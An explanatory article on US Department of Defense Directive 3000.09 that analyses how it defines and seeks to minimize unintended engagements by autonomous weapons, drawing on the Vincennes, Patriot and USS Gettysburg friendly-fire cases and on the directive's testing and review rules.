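# Unintended engagements in US autonomous weapons policy under DoD Directive 3000.09

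## The directive and its definition of an unintended engagement

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the United States military's policy on weapons that can find, choose or attack targets with little or no help from a person. The department first issued it in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. One of its stated purposes is to make unintended engagements rarer and less harmful. The department uses this term, roughly, for the accidental use of force against people or things that the humans in charge did not mean to attack. Examples include a missile that turns away from an enemy tank and homes in on a bus, and an air-defense battery that shoots down a friendly aircraft.

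### Whom the directive binds and what it covers

A directive is an order from the department's leadership to the department itself. Deputy secretaries of defense approved both versions, Ashton Carter in 2012 and Kathleen Hicks in 2023. Congress enacted neither, and the department can rewrite the text without a congressional vote. The latest published version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), binds only the military services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands that run operations, and the other bodies inside the department. Human Rights Watch reviewed the 2023 text with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic and pointed out that it does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, despite the agency's active role in the use of armed drones.

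The directive covers a weapon's design, purchase, testing, and use in combat. Force, as the directive uses the term, includes actions that do not kill anyone or break anything, so jamming an enemy radar can count. The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand (for instance, by laser or wire), mines, unexploded ordnance, or autonomous systems that are not weapons. A surveillance drone is therefore excluded unless it is armed. The directive also does not apply when a mine kills a farmer whom nobody meant to harm.

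The 2012 list of exclusions did not mention systems that are not weapons. Their later addition leaves some doubt about whether the directive covers software that gathers sensor data and picks targets for other weapons to strike. In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande want the department to treat such software as an autonomous weapon in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) says only that it is unclear where AI systems that propose courses of action to commanders would fall.

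### Three kinds of weapon

The directive sorts weapons by who picks the target. The sophistication of the machinery matters much less.

A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. The usual example is a "fire and forget" missile, which steers itself toward an enemy aircraft after a pilot selects the target and launches. Missiles that lock on only after launch also qualify if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

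Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Just Security notes that Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, arguably fits this description. It detects and destroys enemy radars without anyone choosing the particular radar.

An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Phalanx gun on US Navy ships works this way in its automatic mode. It fires at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could aim, and the crew can stop it.

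The directive defines autonomous weapons by what they *can* do and semi-autonomous weapons by what their users *intend* them to do. Some systems fit both definitions. The defense company Anduril markets its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole attack under a supervising operator, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target. If so, according to Just Security, units are using a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one.

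The boundary of a "specific target group" is also unclear. The 2012 text used the phrase without defining it. The 2023 glossary describes it as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excludes a general class or a particular model of tank. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear from the glossary whether each drone may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. This matters for unintended engagements because a drone could strike a tank from another unit, which the operator never selected.

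The directive forbids none of these categories. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. The directive also does not require a human operator to be in the loop, although a defense official told NOTUS in June 2026 that, under the directive, one "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). It requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define those levels. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials.

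### From 2012 to the update that has not appeared

In FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*, Michael Horowitz, who later worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, called the 2012 directive "in many ways the world's first policy statement" on autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense amended the directive once, in May 2017, to correct office titles and references. It labels these changes administrative in the amended text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012).

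Under its own rules, the Defense Department must update or cancel a directive within ten years, so it had until November 2022 to do either with the 2012 version. The new version took effect on 25 January 2023. It is 24 pages long, up from 15. Breaking Defense reported that the additions, which include a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

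President Donald Trump then ordered another revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June 2026, gave the secretary of defense (whom the administration calls the "Secretary of War") 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update, and required annual reviews after that. The update must fit the memorandum's general policy, which calls for both "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum does not mention unintended engagements by name. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) of Arizona raised the subject in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, asking how the new text would prevent friendly fire against US troops and questioning whether 90 days allowed enough time for analysis.

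No revised directive had become public by early December 2026, three months past the deadline, so the 2023 version was still the latest available outside the department. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December on the department's plans for a new command for drones and robotic weapons and did not mention a revised directive. This omission is weak evidence by itself. A law passed for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defense committees of Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive, but the notice need not be public, so an unpublished revision remains possible.

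### Whose intent counts

The 2023 glossary defines an unintended engagement as force against people or things that commanders or operators did not mean to make targets of US military operations. This includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", meaning damage beyond what is consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent.

Under the main part of the definition, whether an engagement is unintended depends on what people meant to attack, not on whether the attack was legal. If a missile veers away from the enemy tank its operator chose and destroys another enemy tank, the engagement is unintended, though the result may be lawful and even welcome. An operator who deliberately fires on civilians commits a crime, but the engagement is intended under this part of the definition.

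The 2012 definition mentioned only what "human operators" intended, and the 2023 definition added commanders. The change matters when the two intend different things. Suppose a commander orders a strike on one warehouse, and the operator misreads the order and selects the warehouse next door. If an engagement is unintended whenever either of them did not intend it, this strike counts, and the 2023 definition is broader than the 2012 one. The wording can also be read to require that neither of them intended the engagement, in which case the strike would not count. The broader reading fits the rest of the directive better, because the glossary lists human error among the causes of the failures that the department wants to prevent.

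Mistakes of fact are harder to classify. NOTUS reported that early in the 2026 war in Iran the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labeled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The people who order such a strike intend to hit the building but not a school. Whether the engagement is "unintended" therefore depends on how the target is described, and the glossary gives no guidance on which description to use. The same problem arises whenever a fully autonomous weapon is used, because no person selects the individual target. People intend only that the weapon engage a kind of object in a certain area during a certain time. The directive does require these weapons to complete engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators, and to stop or obtain further operator input if they cannot.

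### From "resulting in damage to" to "against"

The 2012 directive defined an unintended engagement as force "resulting in damage to" persons or objects that operators did not intend to target. In 2023 the department replaced "resulting in damage to" with "against". Human Rights Watch objected that the definition now seems to cover only force directed at the wrong target and to drop other unintended harm. On its reading, the department would try to avoid a weapon that targeted a civilian, but would take no steps to avoid one that harmed civilians by damaging civilian infrastructure. A defense official had told civil society groups at a briefing on 30 January 2023 that the change was meant to broaden the term to include "anything that is targeted, that wasn't designed to be targeted".

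The official has a point about attacks that do no damage. If a missile locks onto the wrong truck and misses, the 2012 wording does not cover the event, because it requires damage, but the 2023 wording does. The same is true of a jammer that disrupts the wrong radio without damaging it.

Human Rights Watch was concerned with the opposite case, damage to things nobody aimed at. The collateral damage clause, which is the same in both versions, matters in that case, but Human Rights Watch quoted each definition only up to that clause and did not discuss it.

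A missile strike on a vehicle parked in a city street might hit the vehicle, as intended, and also break a water main under the road. Read literally, the opening words of the 2012 definition cover this strike, because force has damaged an object that the operator did not intend to target, while those of the 2023 definition do not, because the force was against the vehicle. Under the 2023 definition, the strike is therefore an unintended engagement only if the broken main is an *unacceptable* level of collateral damage.

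If the rules of engagement forbade strikes likely to cut off the water supply, or the commander had ordered the crew to spare the main, the damage would exceed one of the three limits in the clause. Acceptable damage has to be consistent with all three, so exceeding one should be enough to make the strike an unintended engagement under both texts. To that extent the objection fails, because the definition still covers civilian infrastructure.

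Suppose the commander foresaw the break, judged it proportionate to the value of the vehicle, and was acting under rules that allowed it. The 2023 text does not count this as an unintended engagement. The 2012 text did, if its opening words are taken at face value. But on that reading all incidental damage counted, so the clause adding *unacceptable* damage was redundant. The clause makes more sense if the drafters already meant to exclude acceptable damage in 2012, in which case the rewording changed little here.

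The objection is strongest when nobody considered the water main. The law of war judges a strike by the civilian harm that the attacker could expect, so an unforeseen break may violate no rule, and a commander who did not know about the pipe had no specific intention about it. Read literally, the 2012 wording covered such damage. Under the 2023 wording, one has to argue that the damage went beyond the commander's general intent. Illness in the neighborhood weeks later from lack of clean water is even harder to fit under the definition, because the directive does not define collateral damage or settle whether it includes such indirect harm.

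Another 2023 addition counts against the claim that the department would take no steps. Before a weapon that needs senior approval enters formal development, reviewers must verify that its design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets". The 2012 text had no such requirement. The new requirement protects the water main only from weapons that go through that review, and only in line with what commanders and operators intend.

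### What "minimize" means

Both versions of the directive aim to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. A failure is any loss of a weapon's intended function, whether a software error, an operator's mistake or enemy jamming caused it. In 2023 the department added a sentence to the glossary to explain that minimizing means reducing the likelihood and harm of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

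The last part is reasonable enough, because a literal duty to minimize would favor a weapon that never fires over every other. But the sentence does more than rule out that result. One drone might attack the wrong vehicle once in 500 engagements, while a more cautious version does so once in 5,000 but lets half of its real targets escape. On the ordinary meaning of "minimize", officials would have to choose the cautious drone. Under the 2023 sentence, they could choose the first one if they judged one error in 500 acceptable and needed the extra hits for the mission.

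The sentence also fits awkwardly with the definition of an unintended engagement, which already includes unacceptable collateral damage. Together, they allow for an acceptable level of unacceptable damage. This is less paradoxical than it sounds, because "unacceptable" describes the damage from a single strike, while the "acceptable level" concerns how often such strikes happen and how bad they are. The department therefore makes two separate judgments of acceptability, and the published text gives a numerical threshold for neither.

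The directive requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, but sets none itself. For weapons that need senior approval, it requires plans for testing to a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". A long-range missile should therefore have to meet a stricter standard than a short-range gun that fires only at incoming rockets, but the officials who judge the tests decide how much stricter.

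## How weapons come to strike the wrong targets

The failures that the directive aims to minimize include a loss of intended function and any "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". The Department of Defense lists their causes as human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, coding errors, degraded communications, cyberattacks, supply chain tampering, jamming, spoofing, decoys, other enemy actions, and unanticipated battlefield situations. The 2012 list, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when the first directive came out, was nearly the same.

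On the natural reading of the glossary's phrase "intended or designed", a weapon fails if it does what its engineers designed it to do but not what its commander intended. Accident investigators often use a narrower test, as Ding (2024) notes in *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents. They count software as having failed only if it does not meet its written requirements, so they can conclude that it worked flawlessly and blame the crew.

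An unintended engagement occurs only if a weapon goes astray or the weapon or its crew mistakes something for a target, and nobody stops the attack in time. Many failures do not lead to one. In 1991, a timing error in the software of the Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defense system, contributed to a battery's failure to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile. The missile killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, but this was not an unintended engagement because the battery did not attack the wrong thing.

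### From a cause to a wrong engagement

A crew can strike the wrong target even when its weapon system tracks that target correctly. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship used Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft and controls the ship's missiles. Its altitude readings correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending toward them, as an attacking fighter might. In two accounts of the error, the radar worked but the crew misunderstood the computer's data. Ding traces the mistake partly to the display, which had no indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Sailors had to compare altitude readings taken at different times, in their heads or on scratch pads, during combat. An engineer on the project had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s. In the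 other account, Aegis gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing, so sailors who asked about the old number got the wrong aircraft's altitude.

A hardware or software fault can send a missile off course, display a target where none exists, or disable the signal that identifies an aircraft as friendly. Military aircraft carry an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) transponder, which replies to a coded radio query. An enemy missile doesn't reply, but neither does a friendly jet whose transponder has failed. If the air-defense computer treats a missing reply as a sign of an enemy, a failed power supply on the jet can lead to it being shot down.

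Lost communications can lead to an unintended engagement before or after launch. Before launch, a crew that has lost its data link may not learn that another unit has identified the object on its screen as a friendly aircraft. After launch, a commander may see a bus drive up to the target and order the weapon to break off, but the weapon won't receive the order.

Enemies can cause the same problems on purpose. Jamming drowns out signals, so it can cut a data link or blind a sensor. Spoofing supplies false signals, which can put a weapon in the wrong place or make one object look like another. A cyberattack or a tampered component can change how a weapon behaves. A missile that hits a decoy, such as a dummy tank, has struck something its operator did not want to hit, but whether the engagement was "unintended" depends, as with the girls' school in Iran, on how the target is described. Unlike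 an ordinary fault, an enemy can look for a weakness and use it again.

The last cause on the list can lead a weapon to strike the wrong target even when every part works and no enemy interferes. Suppose engineers build a weapon to recognize armored vehicles by their shape and heat, and test it in a desert where only armies drive anything similar. A commander then uses it near a town, and it attacks a bulldozer with a similar shape and heat. The designers had assumed that nothing else would look like a target, which was false in the town. Engineers call such a system "brittle", meaning that it performs well in the conditions its programmers foresaw and badly in others.

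### The British Tornado

Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. Most of the causes above contributed to at least one of the shootdowns, but the inquiries did not blame enemy interference for either.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only after an operator authorizes the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which would make it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under the directive's definitions. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are easier to make. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance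 not to use automatic mode. But crews used it against Scuds in 1991 because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage every step, and the Army came to rely on it.

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar signals, and the crew's display showed one coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired. The Patriot missile killed both men on board, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

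The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had complied with the rules of engagement for self-defense. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which contains the board's findings, lists eight groups of contributory factors. One was the computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world. The Tornado's flight path met them as the aircraft began to descend, so the computer was working as designed when it classified the Tornado as a missile. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

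The Tornado's transponder probably had a power failure, which the cockpit instruments may not have shown. The Patriot crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. They could not see the wider air picture and did not have the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. (The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its battalion, not that a computer was choosing targets.) The Army had also trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

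*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder. The British account is more useful. A working transponder would have prevented the shootdown, but tighter criteria or a link to someone who knew where the Tornado was might well have prevented it too.

The battery's mode is unclear. The British summary does not name it but describes the crew as deciding to launch, which suggests semi-automatic mode. Hawley, however, blames the Army's reliance on automatic mode for both shootdowns. The difference may have mattered less than it seems, because a crew trained to trust the computer is likely to approve a launch in semi-automatic mode that it would fail to stop in automatic mode.

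### The US Navy F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch, so they ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April 2003, the Patriot system falsely reported a ballistic missile near Karbala. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference, and Ding explains that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks" of nonexistent missiles. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he meant only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found a Navy F/A-18 instead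 of a missile, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

Central Command described the launch differently. In its account, as summarized in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command center each mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Their agreement made them more confident, and the center ordered the launch of two missiles. The two accounts conflict on whether anyone meant to fire at that moment, but in both, the jet had been misclassified before anyone gave an order. If the ghost-track explanation is right, the second battery's report was poor confirmation of the first, since both could have come from the same interference between radars.

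According to Hawley, the second look made matters worse because it gave a routine order to get ready the effect of an order to fire, and the person giving the order did not realize this. After this shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defense, without its specific approval. Hawley thinks this in effect took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so it never became clear how much harm the restriction could have done.

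### Many friendly aircraft, few missiles

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and judged its missile defense a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. But the panel also found that the main IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and that air-defense units shared much less information than people assumed. It was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed the IFF problem. Its last criticism was that Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq it faced nine missiles among about 41,000 coalition flights. The panel recommended giving operators more control.

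The share of a weapon's engagements that are wrong depends heavily on how many of the objects it tracks are hostile. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a weapon tracks 1,000 objects, of which 10 are hostile. It recognizes 95% of the hostile objects, wrongly labels 0.5% of the others as hostile, and fires at everything it labels hostile. On average, it engages 9.5 hostile objects and 4.95 others. About a third of its engagements are therefore wrong, even though it mislabels only one in 200 of the objects that aren't hostile.

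| Hostile objects among 1,000 | Correct engagements | Wrong engagements | Share of engagements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 5.0 | 84% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 5.0 | 34% |
| 100 | 95 | 4.5 | 5% |

The same weapon could look excellent in a test with many targets and be dangerous on a quiet day.

Patriot's actual error rate was far lower than 0.5%. Two wrongful shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, though many of those flights probably never came within a battery's range. But Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft.

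These figures are weak evidence about AI target recognition. Patriot compared radar tracks with criteria written by people, whereas a modern image recognizer learns from examples and may make different mistakes. A commander therefore cannot use the 2003 record to estimate how often a new drone will mistake a bus for a tank. The record is better evidence about what crews do when a usually reliable machine is wrong, a problem that Hawley argues better technology does not remove. The Army changed Patriot's procedures and training after 2003, but he wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests of Patriot software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script.

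### When people decide to fire

A human decision to fire does not reliably prevent unintended engagements either. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against Yemen's Houthi forces, fired two missiles at two of the carrier's own F/A-18s. The first hit its target after the two crew members had ejected, and both survived. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had identified the downed jet as an anti-ship cruise missile and that the captain decided to shoot.

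The causes resemble those of 2003. The Navy's investigation, reported in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), found that a data link had been down for about three hours that evening and that an IFF system had failed repeatedly over the preceding weeks. The sailors on watch believed that both were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed. According to TWZ, the ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. Navy officials said that the IFF software problem also affected other warships.

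The investigators nevertheless judged the captain more harshly than the British board had judged the Patriot crew. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), they called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available and faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. In its own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy blames too little joint training and a "lack of forceful backup", meaning that sailors did not challenge the decision firmly enough. A person in charge can catch a machine's error only by using another source of information.

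### One error, repeated

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons policy, argues that even if a weapon works properly in most conditions, people are worth keeping in the process because they limit how far an error can spread. The damage depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the weapon keeps failing before a person can correct it. A semi-autonomous weapon stops for approval before each new engagement, so an operator who sees it hit the wrong target can refuse the next one. A supervised autonomous weapon continues until the operator notices the problem, understands it and intervenes. A weapon that nobody can supervise may continue until it runs out of ammunition. Other weapons of the same type may share the fault, so Scharre warns of "mass fratricide", in which many weapons attack their own side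 at once.

Suppose a supervised weapon makes two engagements a minute and a fault causes it to misidentify every target. If four minutes pass before anyone intervenes, it makes eight wrong engagements. Ten weapons with the same fault would make 80, if they had enough ammunition and enough objects to shoot at. A four-minute delay is plausible. After the first report that the Gettysburg was firing on friendly jets, the battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times.

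The counter-argument is that automation also prevents errors, because computers do not get tired or frightened. The crew of the Vincennes misreported an altitude that their computer showed correctly. Hawley criticizes Patriot but accepts that a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who insisted on controlling every shot. Scharre concedes that autonomous systems may well outperform people under normal conditions, but argues that they lack the flexibility to cope with abnormal ones.

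Both arguments can be right, because one is mainly about the average number of errors and the other about the worst accident. Suppose human crews make 10 wrong engagements in every 1,000, one at a time, while an autonomous weapon develops a fault only once in every 1,000 but then makes eight wrong engagements in four minutes before anyone stops it. The autonomous weapon makes fewer errors on average, but its eight could do more harm than the crews' 10 if they all hit one convoy or start a fight with a country that was not in the war.

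Scharre's case for human approval also depends on how well people do the job. A general who asked for Hawley's help after the 2003 shootdowns described a Patriot operator's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very bad at this kind of monitoring, and that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. If he is right, an operator who is formally able to stop a weapon may prevent few of the eight wrong engagements in the illustration.

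## Design rules, testing and senior review

Most of the directive's safeguards apply before anyone uses a weapon in combat. Engineers must build in limits and controls, and testers must try the weapon under realistic conditions. Some autonomous weapons also need two rounds of approval from senior officials.

### Limits and controls

The directive requires autonomous weapons to complete engagements within limits on time and area. Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack armored vehicles inside a five-kilometer square during the next 40 minutes. If the drone is still searching when the time runs out, it has to stop or get further input from its operator. If its radio link is down, it can't get that input, so it has to stop. The 2012 directive limited only the time, and the Department of Defense added the area limit in 2023.

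These limits cap the harm that a faulty weapon can do, but the drone could still mistake a bulldozer inside the square for an armored vehicle and attack it. The limits also depend on navigation, so an enemy who spoofs satellite signals could send the drone outside the square while its computer shows it inside.

In 2012 the Department of Defense wrote that testing, training and doctrine "will ensure" that weapons behave as required. In 2023 it promised only "sufficient confidence" that they would. The newer wording is more realistic, since no test can guarantee what a weapon will do in battle, but it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is enough.

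A weapon's controls must be easy for trained operators to understand. They must show the system's status and make clear which actions people perform and which the machine performs. Operators also need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A display that met this standard might have prevented the second Patriot shootdown of 2003, if Hawley's account of the mistaken order is right.

Since 2023 the department has also required "appropriate" technologies and data sources that the relevant staff can inspect and explain. This requirement is hard to meet with image-recognition software, because even its engineers may be unable to say why it labeled a bus as a tank.

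A weapon's protection against tampering and intrusion must match the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or of outside interference. AI components must also withstand spoofing and adversarial attacks, such as a pattern painted on a truck to make software misidentify it.

### Testing before and after fielding

The directive requires developmental testing, which engineers use to find faults while they build a weapon, and operational testing, which shows how it performs in realistic conditions. The tests must include enemies who adapt and take countermeasures, and testers must look for unanticipated behavior. They must also attack the weapon's software repeatedly to see whether it withstands the attacks.

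Rare errors are hard to measure this way. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon attacks the wrong object less than once in 500 engagements, testers would need about 1,500 consecutive engagements without a mistake. For one in 5,000, they would need about 15,000. Few programs could afford that many live shots, so simulation has to supply much of the evidence. The department tells testers to use it whenever feasible when they check software changes. But a simulation contains only the situations its programmers thought to include, and even the live-fire figures hold only if the tests resemble actual combat.

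A software update can make earlier test results obsolete. Engineers describe a weapon by its operating states, such as standby, searching and firing, and the transitions between them. If an update lets a weapon go straight from searching to firing, where it used to wait for an operator, the whole system may need another operational test. In 2012 the department required a regression test after any change, to check that the update had not broken something that worked before. The 2023 text calls for the "best-available" methods and gives the director of operational test and evaluation more say over how much retesting a change needs.

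Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram an AI-based weapon with new data. This would help if a drone kept mistaking bulldozers for tanks, although each correction would also need testing.

After a weapon is fielded, the service that owns it must arrange monitoring for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for more tests. The stated aim is confidence that the weapon "will continue to avoid unintended engagements". Monitoring should catch a move from a desert to a town, for example.

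### The testing office and its budget

The director's office, known as DOT&E, sets standards for operational testing. It approves test plans for the largest programs and for others on its oversight list, and it evaluates whether the weapons it oversees have met the standards. Congress created the office in 1983 after a series of weapons failures, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog group POGO.

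In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut more than half its staff. He argued that it did redundant work and slowed weapons delivery, while former senior defense officials warned about the loss of independent oversight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. The cuts took 99 programs off the oversight list, by POGO's count. The list covers weapons of every kind, and POGO's main example is the Army's new rifle, so the number is weak evidence about autonomous weapons in particular.

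The Pentagon then proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds in its fiscal 2027 request, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Congress sets the final budget, and in a non-binding statement with the fiscal 2026 spending bill, lawmakers credited the office with preventing "catastrophic failure" of weapons and equipment, Capaccio reported for Bloomberg News.

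The cut was still a proposal in July 2026. The House Appropriations Committee had approved a defense spending bill on 24 June by 34 votes to 27 (*Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*, 2026). But the bill had no date for a floor vote, and most experts expected a stopgap law to last until after the November elections, according to JED's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 Defense Appropriations Act* (2026). Stopgap laws usually continue the previous year's funding, so one would postpone the decision on the cut.

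The directive's testing rules apply whether or not DOT&E oversees a weapon, so a smaller office doesn't excuse the services from testing. But without DOT&E oversight, a service has more freedom to judge the operational tests of a weapon it wants to buy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in June 2026 that the drive to field weapons faster could outpace the testing office, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

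### Who approves a weapon, and what they check

Three senior officials must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless it falls into one of four exempt categories. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking US military officer, take part in both reviews. The third reviewer is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. A working group with members from the department's policy, legal, testing and AI offices, among others, supports the reviewers.

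Early research needs no approval. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not cover the science and technology phase. Breaking Defense noted that even the most advanced autonomous weapons programs were then in that phase. Formal development begins after a program has finished its preliminary design. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, and a service cannot avoid the second review by calling the weapon a prototype.

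| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, procedures and training allow it, along with lawful use |
| Time and area | The weapon stays within intended limits, or else stops or asks | No separate check |
| Non-targets | The design and planned use account for risks to them | No separate check |
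| Failures | The design minimizes their probability and consequences | Protections and a monitoring plan are in place |
| Testing | Plans meet a standard that fits the consequences of an unintended engagement | Tests assess the weapon in line with those consequences and show that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Training and controls | No separate check | Training is adequate and operators can understand the controls |
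| AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | Use of the AI will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Only the testing checks mention unintended engagements by name, but the checks on failures cover them too, given how the glossary defines minimizing failures.

The specific checks on time, area and non-targets come only before development, when reviewers have a design but no finished weapon. If operational tests later showed that the weapon often mistook farm vehicles for military ones, officials could refuse approval on that evidence, or because the weapon could not be used lawfully. But the second list does not require them to reconsider risks to non-targets separately.

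The check on AI principles depends on how closely projects follow the department's guidelines. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, October 2026) describes a GAO report in which officials acknowledged that AI weapons and other projects did not always follow the guidelines closely. GAO's survey included target-recognition projects. The finding gives senior reviewers a reason to look beyond a program's written plans, though it does not show that they approved a weapon that broke the guidelines.

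A modified weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers them. The directive doesn't define "substantially". If engineers retrain a drone's image recognizer every month, each change might be small, but after a year the software could behave very differently from the version officials approved. A military service can ask the working group whether a weapon needs a review.

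### The four exemptions

The department exempts these weapons from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the department intends them to operate autonomously
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with people in them, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, by intercepting materiel targets in attacks that are very fast or threaten to overwhelm the defenses
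- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels against materiel targets
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets, such as radar jammers

Weapons exempt from senior review still have to meet the design and testing rules and pass a legal review. Purchasing guidance must also require officials to document, before development and before fielding, why a weapon is exempt.

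The directive's flow chart shows the order in which officials apply these rules. They first check whether an earlier senior approval covers the weapon, or whether its only intended use is semi-autonomous. If neither is true, they check the other three exemptions. If none applies, the weapon needs a review.

A ship's Phalanx gun is autonomous when it fires at incoming missiles in its automatic mode, so the exemption from senior review for semi-autonomous weapons doesn't cover it. It is still exempt because it defends a crewed ship against fast materiel targets under human supervision.

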